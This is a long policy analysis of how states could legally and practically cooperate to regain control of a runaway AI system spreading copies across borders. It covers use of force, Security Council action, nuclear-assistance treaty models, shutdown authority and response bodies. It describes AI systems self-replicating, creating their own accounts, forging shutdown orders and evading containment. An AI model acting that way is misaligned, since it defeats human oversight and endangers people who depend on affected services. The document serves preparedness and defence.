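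Terranova writes about armed groups that use AI as a weapon, but her main objection to the "unwilling or unable" test is even stronger for runaway systems. A lack of resources can count as evidence that a state is unable to act, and the poorest countries will have the fewest resources for fighting advanced AI. They would be the most exposed to foreign force even if they had done nothing wrong. She would therefore drop the word "unable" and allow force only where the state is unwilling to act.

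In the hypothetical, this change would protect B as long as B was trying to solve the problem. A government could easily show that it is willing by accepting foreign experts, and refusing them without a good reason would make this much harder. C would lose the option of bombing a cooperative but helpless neighbour, though that seems a small loss because D's engineers could then enter the building with B's permission.

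Other limits would apply even under the broadest version of the doctrine. Force has to be necessary and proportionate, and destroying one data centre is pointless if the system is running elsewhere. D may fight on C's behalf only if C considers itself the victim of an armed attack and asks for help. C and D must report their actions to the Security Council immediately. B may also see the strike as an armed attack on itself and claim a right to respond.

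### Authorisation by the Security Council

The Security Council could remove most of these legal difficulties. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it can take binding measures once it finds a threat to the peace, which does not have to be military. In 2014 it described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as a threat to international peace and security. An AI system that was disabling hospitals in several countries could also qualify, and the Council would not have to decide whether B was at fault or whether anyone had carried out an attack.

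Article 41 lets the Council order measures short of force, such as interrupting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". The Council could therefore tell every state to cut its connections to the data centre. It could also order B to isolate the machines and admit D's team, or authorise D to delete the copies remotely. If such measures were inadequate, Article 42 would let it authorise force. UN members must carry out the Council's binding decisions, which override conflicting obligations under other treaties.

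A Security Council decision under Chapter VII of the UN Charter needs nine votes out of fifteen, with no vote against it from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council tries to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council acts under Chapter VII. The United States could therefore veto a Chapter VII resolution about an American model, and China could veto one about a data centre on its territory.

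The Security Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait the day it happened, in August 1990. But its first resolution on COVID-19 came more than three months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in 2020, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the WHO. An emergency involving an American or Chinese AI company could easily cause a similar dispute.

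If a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can meet in an emergency session within 24 hours and recommend action. This could put a lot of political pressure on B, but a recommendation does not oblige B to let anyone in. The Council could also agree in advance on what states may do after certain kinds of confirmed incident. Agreement might be easier before members know whose model is involved, although the same uncertainty may make them reluctant to give up the veto.

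### Whether states should have a wider right to act

The best argument for a wider right is that an incident may outpace human decisions, as Gruetzemacher warns. B's ministers may be asleep or unable to agree. If copies of the system can leave B within minutes, requiring consent lets one slow government put every other country at risk, and nobody else can undo that decision once the system has spread. A careful deletion may do B almost no harm. It seems strange to protect B's authority over a few servers if that means thousands of deaths abroad, especially if B would probably have consented.

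Supporters could also limit the right to deleting or isolating copies that no legitimate user needs, and require D to try to contact B first and report fully afterwards. The right would exclude force and military systems, and D would have to pay for any damage its mistakes caused. Such a right would modestly extend the 1969 convention.

Opponents would reply that D may be wrong. Even Hugging Face misjudged what the agents were after, and a foreign intelligence service might know less than Hugging Face did. D might destroy logs that B's own team needed, and a clumsy attempt could warn an adversarial system that people were looking for it. The urgency used to justify acting without consent also makes mistakes more likely, because it leaves D less time to check.

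A wider right would also be a convenient pretext, as necessity was for Germany in 1914. A government could use a supposed rescue to look around a military network, and B could rarely prove what the intruder had really wanted. The ICJ observed in 1949 that only strong states could make much use of such a right, so in this setting the computers entered would mostly be those of small countries.

Escalation is probably the most serious danger. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which players acted as senior American officials and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In a real emergency, B's officials would be holding a similar meeting. They would see unknown intruders deleting files in one of their data centres and might conclude that D was behind the whole attack. If B and D were nuclear powers, this misunderstanding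 could be worse than the original incident.

Article 25 already offers D a reasonable defence for a limited deletion when the danger is confirmed, B does not respond and nothing else will work. A wider right would mainly help states that want to act on early, uncertain warnings, and the case for it seems weakest there because mistakes and pretexts are most likely. But the system is also easiest to stop in the early hours, so keeping the present rule could one day lead to very serious harm.

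Some lawyers would leave the law unchanged and treat a justified breach leniently. An independent commission took a similar view of NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, calling it "illegal but legitimate". The *Corfu Channel* judgment gives this approach some support, since the only remedy against Britain was a declaration that it had broken the law. D could save the patients, admit the breach and ask for leniency. The risk is that governments would come to expect it.

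Consent in advance would avoid much of the problem if it also applied when officials do not respond. B could, for example, let D isolate certain machines whenever B's officials do not answer an emergency call within thirty minutes. B would then know who was in its network and why. This would help when officials cannot be reached, but not when a government wants to keep foreigners out whatever the consequences.

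## The terms of an assistance mission

If State B lets State D's engineers work on its data centre, the two governments must settle who gives the orders, what the engineers may see and when they must stop. The best existing model is the nuclear assistance convention of 1986. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lists 131 parties, including China, the United States and four international organisations. Much of the convention would suit an AI emergency with small changes, but it does not cover some of the questions B and D are most likely to disagree about, such as who may order a shutdown. There also seems to be no settled practice for AI.

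### How a nuclear mission works

Article 2 of the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986, as printed by the Centre for International Law) lets a state ask for help whether or not the accident began on its territory. Under the same rule for AI, both State B, where the copies are running, and State C, whose hospitals are failing, could ask. The requesting state must specify what kind of help it needs and, where practicable, send the information a helper needs to decide whether it can assist. If the requesting state cannot specify the kind of help, the two governments work it out together. This would often happen with AI, because State B may know only that it has lost control of its machines.

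A state that receives a request must promptly reply with what help it can offer and on what terms. Parties also list in advance the experts and equipment they could lend, and the price. Article 4 requires each party to name a contact point that is available at all hours and has authority to make requests and accept offers. With a list of these contact points, D would know whether the person on the phone can speak for B.

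Article 3 gives the requesting state overall direction of the help on its territory, while the helper should name someone to supervise its own people and equipment. In the hypothetical, an official in B could tell D's team to isolate one hall of servers first, and D's team leader would decide which engineers do it and how. B would also provide workspace, protect the visitors and make sure they got their equipment back. These terms apply "unless otherwise agreed", so if B had no experts, it could hand overall direction to D. That might save time, but B could find it hard to take charge again partway through the mission.

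Article 6 requires both sides to protect any confidential information they learn and to use it only for the agreed help. The helper must also make every effort to coordinate with the requesting state before telling the public about its work. The article provides no way to check that either side has complied.

Under Article 7, the helper may work for free. When deciding whether to charge, it must consider where the accident began and the needs of developing countries and countries without nuclear facilities. If it charges, the requesting state repays its costs, even for an accident that began elsewhere. For AI, the equivalent of a country without nuclear facilities might be one with data centres but no advanced developer. An AI agreement could make the developer cover these costs, as long as D did not wait for payment before starting.

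Article 8 protects D's staff from arrest and lawsuits in B over acts they perform as part of their duties, if D has notified B of the staff and B has accepted them. Without this protection, an engineer who deleted a customer's files could face prosecution under B's computer misuse law. D's staff and equipment are also exempt from taxes, and B may not seize the equipment. The staff must still respect B's laws, and B does not have to give these privileges to its own nationals or permanent residents.

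The ban on seizure is more troublesome for AI than for nuclear accidents, because a portable drive can hold stolen model weights. If the helper asks, the convention requires B to help decontaminate equipment before its return. For AI, B should make that decision, and the simplest rule is that the helper leaves behind every storage device that has been connected to B's machines and B pays to replace it.

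Under Article 9, other countries on the route must "seek to facilitate" the transit of people and equipment. This is a weak obligation if a customs office is holding replacement servers. Article 11 lets either side, after appropriate consultations, request an end to the mission in writing at any time, and the two then arrange a proper conclusion. D might do this if copies appeared in its own hospitals. With remote access, however, B should be able to cut the connection before consulting.

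States can opt out of some of the most important terms when they join: the specific immunities and tax exemptions in Article 8, the main rules on damage claims in Article 10, and the procedure in Article 13 that lets either side take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year of failed talks. Algeria, for example, rejected both the immunities and the rules on claims, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident* also lists China, France, Germany, India and Japan among the parties with declarations or reservations, but does not specify which articles these concern.

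D therefore could not assume that its engineers were safe from arrest just because B had joined a similar AI treaty. Banning opt-outs would solve this but might deter some governments from joining. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each state's opt-outs beside its emergency contact details, so that D could see at once what it still had to negotiate.

### Who may order a shutdown

The parties to an AI emergency may be more divided than those to a reactor accident, who all want the release of radiation to stop. C wants the copies shut down immediately, but B's clinics may depend on the data centre running them, the developer may want its model back, and D may want to study it. Giving B overall direction of the mission is still the right starting point, because B's population bears most of the harm from a shutdown there. But the agreement should name the official who decides, and a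 deputy for when that official cannot be reached.

| Decision | Who may order it | Who may block it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a single machine for an hour | B's operator or D's team leader | Nobody, unless the machine supports emergency care |
| Shutting down the data centre | B's named official | Nobody outside B |
| Deleting the copies | B's named official | D's team leader, for an hour, if evidence would be lost and no lives are at risk |
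| Reconnecting the data centre | B's named official | D's team leader, until independent checks are complete |

The table makes stopping easier than restarting because a mistaken reconnection could let the system escape again, while a mistaken isolation lasts an hour. D's power to block reconnection is unusual, and some governments would consider it an insult to their sovereignty. B could always get around the block by ending the mission, but it would have to do so openly, which would warn C that the danger might not be over.

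State A and its developer should not have a veto over a shutdown in B, because a shutdown may lose the developer money. B should still listen to them, since the developer may know, for instance, that cutting the power would start backup copies elsewhere. D's engineers should also be free to refuse an order they think is dangerous.

An adversarial system might forge an order, so B could require two officials to confirm a full shutdown by separate routes. Pakistan similarly requires at least two people, and perhaps three, to authenticate the launch codes for its nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016). Requiring two confirmations to isolate one machine would take too long.

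### Whether to save the model or destroy it

B and D should settle the aim before the team starts, because it affects what the team does. Cutting the power stops the copies quickly, but it erases the computers' working memory, which may hold the only record of what the system was doing. If the aim is to understand the system, the team might disconnect the machines from the network and leave them running for a while, although this is risky if the isolation is imperfect.

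Destroying every copy in B usually does little harm if the developer still has the original. The choice is harder if somebody, or the system itself, has changed the copy in B, because investigators might need it to find out why control failed. A sensible default would be to remove all running copies but let B keep one that is encrypted, offline and switched off. B and the developer could each hold half of the key, so that neither could open the copy alone. D would keep no copy, which would reassure B that D had not come to acquire the model, but it could examine the stored copy in B if both keyholders agreed.

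### Access, sealed rooms and evidence

Most of the work does not require access to the weights. D's engineers can search for exact copies using a file's digital fingerprint, a short number computed from its contents that does not reveal them. This method misses copies that have changed even slightly, so the team would also have to look for unusual activity and large unexplained files. The team should see the weights only if these searches fail.

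B should give each engineer a personal account that expires within a day and records every command. If the engineers shared the data centre's master passwords, B could not tell afterwards who had done what, though sharing would be quicker at first. The system may also have created accounts of its own, as OpenAI's models did, so B would have to look for forgotten access anyway and should cancel D's accounts at the same time.

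When the team does need the weights, it can work in a sealed environment, a room of computers with no outside network connection. D's team brings in its tools on new drives that B has scanned. Only written findings may leave, and both sides read them first. METR accepted a similar review at OpenAI, but B could misuse this review to hide its own mistakes. The agreement should list what B may remove, such as passwords and patients' names, and let D's team state publicly that something is missing.

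Before wiping a machine, the team should copy its logs and record a fingerprint of each file so that others can later check that nobody has altered the files. B would keep the originals. If patients would die during the copying, the team has to give up the evidence.

Under a clause copied from Article 6, D could use what it learns only for the assistance. It could not warn a fifth country that the copies were heading there, or give C's courts the logs that show who was to blame. An AI agreement needs an exception for warnings that applies immediately, without B's approval, and covers the addresses, stolen keys and software flaws the system is using. Evidence for courts is less urgent and can go through B, as long as the agreement requires B to preserve whatever C has asked for.

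### Help from the helper's own territory

Article 3 gives the requesting state direction of the help "within its territory". This wording fits a visiting team but not an engineer in D whose commands take effect in B. The convention also lets a state send accident victims abroad for treatment or temporary shelter, and the country that receives them coordinates that help. By analogy, D could direct its analysts when they study logs at home, while B would direct any work that changes a machine in B, wherever the engineer is.

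Remote engineers also need legal protection. Even if they never enter B during the emergency, B's police could arrest them if they visit years later. B should accept them by name, as it would visiting engineers, and make them connect through a gateway that B can close. D's police or intelligence agencies may have legal powers to demand the data the engineers receive. D should promise not to use those powers, and to delete the data once the mission and any legal proceedings are over.

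### What Pakistan accepted and refused

Both sides risk losing secrets in such a mission. D's team may learn how a model works or leave a backdoor in B's network, and B may learn D's methods or keep tools that D does not normally export. The United States and Pakistan faced a similar problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Washington feared that terrorists might steal Pakistani nuclear weapons. The United States spent almost $100 million over six years on a secret programme to help guard them, according to a New York Times report summarised in Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007).

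The United States shared equipment and training with Pakistan. Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan’s Nuclear Stockpile*, mentions intrusion detectors and equipment for tracking nuclear material. Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, trained about 200 Pakistanis, who then trained others at home. American training also helped Pakistan set up a programme to check the reliability of people who work with the weapons.

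Washington withheld permissive action links from Pakistan, although they were the item many American experts most wanted to share. These locks stop a weapon from detonating without the right code. State Department officials thought sharing them would violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law, and others feared it would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. Pakistan suspected that the locks might contain a secret "kill switch", according to the New York Times report quoted in *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007).

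Pakistan refused to let Americans visit the sites or meet their staff. The equipment went to the military body that runs the arsenal, and Lewis points out that the United States did not know where it ended up. One Pakistani official called access to the sites a "red line", and another said that Pakistan would "pick and choose" among security measures and accept only "non-intrusive" ones, according to the Congressional Research Service.

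Accounts differ on how strictly Washington kept to its own limits. CJR's *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007) explains that American officials could often share equipment with other uses, such as fencing, but not equipment that was useful only in weapons. NBC nevertheless reported that the United States had helped Pakistan develop the locks. Its producer, Robert Windrem, said that the two countries had discussed how the locks worked, and that any country able to build a nuclear weapon could easily make them. If he is right, giving advice instead of equipment protected few secrets. D would have the same difficulty if B had good engineers, because they might be able to build a search tool once D explained how it works. If B had no such engineers, D could safely give the explanation, but it would help B little.

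By 2010 Lewis thought the programme had substantially reduced the risk of theft. But he warned that if Pakistan believed the programme had revealed where its weapons were, it might assemble them in a crisis and move them into the field, where they would be easier to steal. After the American raid on Osama bin Laden the following year, Deccan Herald's *Pakistan's nuclear weapons vulnerable to theft* relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that Pakistan was dispersing weapons components to hide them from the United States. A government that distrusts its helper may similarly move copies of a secret model to places the helper does not know about, which would make the search harder.

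Governments that deeply distrust each other can still cooperate usefully if the helper accepts that it will not see the results, as this case shows. The helper could accept that because Pakistan still controlled its weapons and the two governments had years to work. In the hypothetical, C and D need to know whether the copies are gone, because they may be next. Outsiders can check part of this without entering B, for example by watching whether attack traffic from B stops, but a dormant copy sends no traffic. Some inspection inside B, of a kind Pakistan would have refused, is therefore hard to avoid.

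How each step is done determines whose secrets are at risk. In the 1970s French experts described their plans for making nuclear weapons safer, and the Americans told them in general terms whether they were on the right track. This protected American secrets, but Lewis notes that the French apparently disclosed a lot about their designs. If B runs D's search tool itself, as it might in a military laboratory, B's model is better protected, but D has to trust B to delete the tool afterwards.

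Publicity was another source of friction. The New York Times withheld the story for more than three years after the American government argued that disclosure could harm the programme. Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007) reports that Pakistan rejected the published account as distorted. B may likewise want D's mission kept quiet, and D can reasonably agree unless silence would leave other states without a warning.

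### How export controls could block the help

Article 8 of the nuclear convention obliges the requesting state to let equipment in, but the convention does not require the assisting state to permit its export. Export controls, the laws that require a licence before certain technology goes abroad, could therefore block help that both governments want. The United States has recently shown that it is prepared to apply these controls broadly to AI.

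On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Anthropic could not block foreigners alone at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners and foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, access to Fable returned on 1 July, but Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions in late July.

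The legal basis for the order is disputed. The department had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely was not an export, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But if D were the United States and the department issued a similar order, D could need a licence to let B's defenders query an American model over the internet, which would otherwise be the fastest help available. A foreign engineer on D's own team might need permission too. B should also prepare to lose access to a tool halfway through the work, for instance by having an open-weight model ready, as Hugging Face advises.

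The rules for weights, by contrast, have loosened. A January 2025 rule placed a specific control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule removed it on 19 November 2026. An American developer that wants to send weights to a sealed room in B therefore no longer faces that control, though the Commerce Department could still try to stop the transfer with an individual letter like the one to Anthropic.

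The same rule tightens controls on advanced chips by requiring licences, with some exceptions, for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. It also requires a licence for chips going to a data centre in any country if the centre supplies companies from China and certain other countries with more than 12 million units of remote computing power, measured on an official scale of processing performance. If B is Malaysia and has to replace its contaminated servers, the new ones could be held in an American warehouse while officials consider the licence application.

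Lending computing power remotely may also be subject to US export controls. American officials used to say that providing computing capacity was not an export, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule restricting remote access as a significant departure from that view. The rule imposes duties on the companies that hold the chips as well as those that sell them, including data-centre operators outside the United States. An operator in a third country would have to check these duties before lending a Chinese company a lot of capacity in an emergency.

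Governments have good reasons for such controls, since a tool that finds weaknesses in a runaway system may also find them in a hospital's systems. But they can do most of the checking in advance. D could issue a standby licence that takes effect when B makes a confirmed request. The licence would name the tools, the people in B who may use them and the date by which B must delete them. B would also know beforehand what D was not prepared to send.

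### Deciding when control has been regained

The nuclear convention lets either side end the mission but does not define when the emergency is over. After a reactor accident, instruments can measure whether radiation has fallen to a safe level. No comparable measurement exists for AI, and failing to find more copies of the system does not prove that none are left.

A practical test could have four parts. B's operator must be able to stop every system still running, and must have tried doing so. Searches of live machines, backups and disconnected disks must find no unauthorised copy. The operator must have replaced every password and access key the system could have seen. Finally, the machines must run for a set period under close monitoring, with limited network access and no sign of the system.

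The Hugging Face incident suggests that this period should be fairly long, since trouble returned a day after OpenAI restarted its tests and again a week after many of the attacking agents had stopped. Thirty days would have covered both recurrences, though the number is somewhat arbitrary. A hospital could not go that long without its computers, so B would have to reconnect essential services first.

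People who did not carry out the removal should check the results, because people tend to miss their own mistakes. B would make the final decision, but if D's team leader disagreed, B should have to pass the objection on to C. The emergency powers can end before the search does. Once B can stop the system easily and reliably, control is no longer lost in the strict sense, even if engineers are still searching for old copies. D's engineers should then lose their power to isolate machines without asking.

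### Model terms for States B and D

B and D could agree on the following terms before an emergency. The deadlines are starting points that they should test in an exercise.

1. B sends its request through its listed contact point and tells D what it knows. D confirms the request by a second route and replies within two hours with what it can provide, the cost and any legal restrictions.
2. B's named official directs the mission. D's team leader supervises D's staff, who may refuse an order they consider dangerous.
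3. B's operator or D's team leader may isolate a machine for up to an hour, unless it supports emergency care. Only B's official may shut down the data centre. Until independent checks are complete, B reconnects it only with the agreement of D's team leader.
4. The aim is to remove every copy that B's operator does not control. B may keep one encrypted copy offline for investigators. D keeps none.
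5. D's staff use personal accounts that expire after 24 hours and record every command. They may examine the weights only in a sealed room in B.
6. The team copies the logs before wiping a machine, unless the delay would endanger life. B preserves the originals and any evidence that C has requested.
7. Both sides use what they learn only for the mission, for warnings to states at risk and for legal proceedings. Neither needs the other's approval to send a warning.
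8. D's staff have the same duties and legal protection whether they work in B or remotely. Remote staff connect through a gateway that B can close at any time.
9. D arranges standby export licences in advance and tells B which tools it might have to withdraw. B may have a country that both trust inspect D's tools, and deletes them when the mission ends. Storage devices that have touched B's machines stay in B.
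10. B repays D's costs unless D waives them, and may recover the money from the developer. D does not delay its help because of a dispute over payment.
11. Either side may end the mission immediately. If B allows it, D's staff spend up to four hours leaving the machines in a safe state and briefing B's staff.
12. B declares control regained after all four parts of the test and 30 days of monitoring. It sends C the results, including any objection from D.

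## Who could organise the help

Even with good terms ready to sign, State B needs to know whom to call, and whoever answers has to find suitable experts and get them to the right place. No organisation appears to have that job for AI, but several do it for radiation accidents and ordinary cyberattacks.

### Three arrangements already in use

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs an emergency centre in Vienna with staff on call at all hours. When a country needs more experts or equipment than it has, the centre can look for help in the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), a register of those that governments are willing to lend. According to the IAEA's *Response and Assistance Network (RANET)*, states can fulfil their obligations under the 1986 assistance convention by registering. They can offer, for example, to measure people's radiation doses or advise on cleaning a building.

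The register has grown slowly. Member states decided to create it in 2000, and the thirtieth country joined in 2016, according to the IAEA (2016). Gulf Today (2024) counted 43 countries by March 2024, about a third of the number that have joined the convention.

A listing does not guarantee help. Any IAEA member may ask for the assistance the United Arab Emirates has registered, but the Emirati government has to approve each request. The Emirati entry includes two hospitals and the company that operates the country's nuclear reactors. A government could list an AI developer's engineers in the same way, if the developer agreed.

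In 2010 a Mexican team went to Honduras to examine a radioactive source of a kind used in cancer treatment. More recently, Ukraine has received equipment through the network, according to the IAEA (2023). Countries can move from receiving help to giving it. Brazil needed foreign experts in 1987, after scavengers in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and has now registered with the IAEA as a helper. But because each government decides case by case, nobody can tell B in advance when a team will arrive.

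The EU Cybersecurity Reserve relies on private companies instead. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, buys their services in advance and assesses requests from national cyber authorities. Under *Regulation (EU) 2025/38 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), member states get help only if they ask for it, the help supplements their own efforts, and ENISA must answer them within 48 hours. The European Commission has set aside €36 million for three years, and 47 companies are involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Organizations in Case of Cyber-Attacks*. ENISA can convert unused services into preparation for future incidents, according to its *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*.

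The reserve serves critical sectors, including hospitals and data centres. If B and C were both EU members, B could therefore ask for help with the runaway copies and C for help with its hospitals.

Countries outside the EU must meet three further conditions, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*: their agreement with the EU's digital funding programme must provide for such support, they must have prepared adequately for incidents, and the help must fit the EU's policy towards them. *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1458* (Council of the EU, 2025) made Moldova eligible in July 2025. The Commission proposed admitting Ukraine on 18 May 2026, and the Council agreed on 16 June. That took about four weeks, which is quick for the EU but far too slow if B applies only after it has lost control. We cannot tell how well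 the reserve works in practice, because ENISA does not disclose who has used it.

In the third arrangement, one government sends its own people. In April 2022 the criminal group Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and then other agencies. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on 8 May. The United States, Israel, Spain and Microsoft helped, and Spain supplied software that blocks ransomware. But another attack at the end of May forced the public health service to switch off its computers. In 2023 the United States promised $25 million to strengthen the country's defences.

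In July 2022, hackers whom Albania and the United States linked to Iran disrupted Albania's online public services. Albania brought in Microsoft, and American officials were working in the country within weeks. The US military then sent a cyber team for about three months to look for other intruders. These "hunt forward" teams go only where a government invites them, and by early 2023 they had carried out more than 40 missions in over 20 countries. The missions also teach the United States how its adversaries work before they use the same methods against American targets.

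| | RANET | EU Cybersecurity Reserve | National cyber teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Any IAEA member | EU states and institutions, and approved associated countries | Any state the helper is willing to assist |
| Who decides | The government that registered the help | ENISA for member states; other countries first need the Council's approval | The assisting government |
| Speed | No guaranteed time | An answer within 48 hours for member states | Days for remote advice, often weeks for a visiting team |
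| Who pays | The helper or the requesting state, as they agree | The EU budget | Usually the helper |
| Known use | Occasional, including in Honduras and Ukraine | Not public | More than 40 American missions by early 2023 |

The reserve is probably the best model for the first days of an AI emergency, because its experts are already chosen and paid. National teams may be more skilled, but Costa Rica and Albania, which received their help, were both on good terms with Washington, so a government with few powerful friends would have more reason to want a reserve or a register.

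### Candidates for AI

The international network of AI safety and security institutes has the most relevant expertise. The institutes are mostly government bodies that test advanced models. Nine countries and the EU founded the network in November 2024, without China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an accurate name for its work, which is comparing test methods and running joint tests. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the members had given it a mandate to respond to emergencies.

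*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, still considers the network the most viable home for international rapid-response teams. Its institutes already work together, and some have agreements with leading developers. But a team that tests models during office hours would need night shifts, training in incident response and permission to work abroad. The institutes also generally have no power to give orders to data centres.

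Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) already handle cyber incidents, warn each other about attacks, and in many countries have someone on duty at all hours. More than 700 teams belong to FIRST, an international association whose members include Chinese and American teams, so B's national CERT would probably already know its counterpart in D. CERTs would be good at finding stolen keys and blocking traffic, but few have specialists who can explain why a model behaves as it does or predict how it will respond to attempts to contain it. Political conflict can also disrupt cooperation between teams. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

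The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies has the broadest membership behind it. It coordinates digital policy and supports the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, but it has no response teams and cannot order a government or company to act. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that it could write protocols for cross-border incidents without a new treaty. It could also keep a register of experts, much as the UN has kept a directory of government contacts for serious cyber incidents since 2024. It would be unwise to make the office responsible for regaining control of an AI system, particularly while the UN is cutting its spending.

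A bilateral arrangement can go into much more detail, because only two governments have to agree. The planned channel between the United States and China is for warnings, and the 2024 agreement between the American and British institutes covers testing and research. Neither appears to commit anyone to send help. An agreement with D is useless to B if D does not have the right experts. But most leading developers are American or Chinese, so B could cover many of them through agreements with those two governments. Getting both agreements might be difficult if either government regarded B as aligned with the other.

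These bodies could divide the work. B's CERT could take the first call and begin isolating machines, an AI institute could provide people who understand the model, and the UN office could keep the register up to date. States would settle beforehand, in bilateral agreements, who may enter which systems. This arrangement would be quicker to set up than a new international agency, though B would need to name one official to coordinate everyone.

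A coordinator can lend only the experts its members have. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Only around 40% had relatively stable arrangements for responding to AI incidents and recovering from them. Fewer than 30% had such arrangements for cross-border warnings and joint exercises, although more than half regularly took part in international bodies.

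These figures may miss plans that governments keep secret. But 13 of the 24 countries were rich and only three were in the two lowest income groups, so the position worldwide is probably worse. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a discussion in which 36 experts noted that, after an incident, investigators often cannot find out which system was involved, how someone had modified it or where else it is running. Even a skilled foreign team would lose time establishing these facts.

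### Chatham House's proposals

Wilkinson and colleagues think rivalry between governments makes binding cooperation on AI nearly impossible in normal times. A crisis could briefly change that, so they want governments to prepare plans in advance.

One proposal is to draft treaties in advance. Governments would agree on the scope, the language and the main obligations, and design the rest as modules to add or leave out depending on the emergency. This has worked before. The United States had drafted an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

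Wilkinson and colleagues would postpone the hardest questions, including enforcement, cost-sharing and the limits of sovereignty, to make drafting easier. That would not work well for assistance, though it may be sensible for a general treaty on AI. Whether D's engineers may enter B's data centre is a question about sovereignty, and if the draft leaves it open, the two governments will have to answer it during the emergency.

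They would also give AI institutes formal roles in a crisis and the money to carry them out. Governments would define beforehand which events trigger emergency powers, such as the power to demand data from a company or temporarily restrict its operations. Courts could review how governments used these powers. With a legal mandate, B's institute could get information from a data centre without first persuading its owner.

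Finally, they want technical means of intervention. Developers would build in shutdown switches and circuit breakers that interrupt dangerous outputs, while governments would invest in forensics and monitoring. Rapid-response teams would start among allies that already share intelligence. This is realistic, but the teams would be weakest when a Chinese model was involved, because they would have little contact with its developer.

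The financial crisis of 2007–08 is one of three past crises that support the case for preparing. It hit all the major economies at once, officials understood fairly well how it was spreading, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. Governments then strengthened the rules for banks. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in those rules, which is a good reason for countries like B to take part in planning now.

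WannaCry, a malicious program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, infected over 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Private companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre led the first response, and by that evening an independent researcher had stopped the spread by registering a web address. Britain afterwards centralised its response to cyber crises, but little changed internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the fact that no institution had the authority or a prepared procedure.

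COVID-19 showed that governments can cooperate poorly even against a shared danger that kills millions of people. They argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization (WHO) could not enforce its advice.

Three crises are too few to show which conditions matter most. Wilkinson and colleagues also mainly want to explain how lasting rules emerge, which takes months or years, whereas B has to stop the copies within hours or days. WannaCry is the most useful of the three for that purpose. Informal contacts between experts worked faster than diplomacy could have, but the defenders were also lucky that WannaCry contained a simple way to stop it. A misaligned system might not have one.

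If an American model disabled hospitals in China but not in the United States, the harm would be one-sided, and Beijing might suspect an attack. The two governments would then have much less reason to cooperate than central banks had during the 2008 financial crisis.

### Fitting AI into China's emergency system

China already has a general system for emergencies. Its emergency law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 apply the four phases to generative AI and sort incidents into four levels of severity.

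*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a duty on developers to say in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for, what result would count as too dangerous and what they would do then. A developer might promise to tighten security if a model learned to copy itself to other computers. The tests would fit into the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare their proposal to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes.

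They therefore focus more on avoiding an emergency than on rescuing a country from one, and their advice is for Chinese regulators. But their approach would help foreign responders indirectly. A developer that had already tested how its model copies itself could tell B what to look for. The tests would also give officials an earlier reason to warn other countries, if they were willing to.

The main advantage over Chatham House's plan is that AI emergencies would fall under a system that already directs hospitals, power companies and local officials, which an AI institute has no authority to do. A single chain of command would also make it clearer whom D should call. In Australia, by contrast, OpenAI's warning took nine days to get from an agency's mailbox to the prime minister's office.

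The disadvantage is that emergency managers may know little about AI, and officials in a strict hierarchy may be slow to report bad news. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that China's current rules mostly deal with content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. B could combine the two approaches by making its emergency agency responsible for the overall response and giving its AI institute a seat in the control room, which would not require China's political system.

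### When the experts work for a few companies in two rival states

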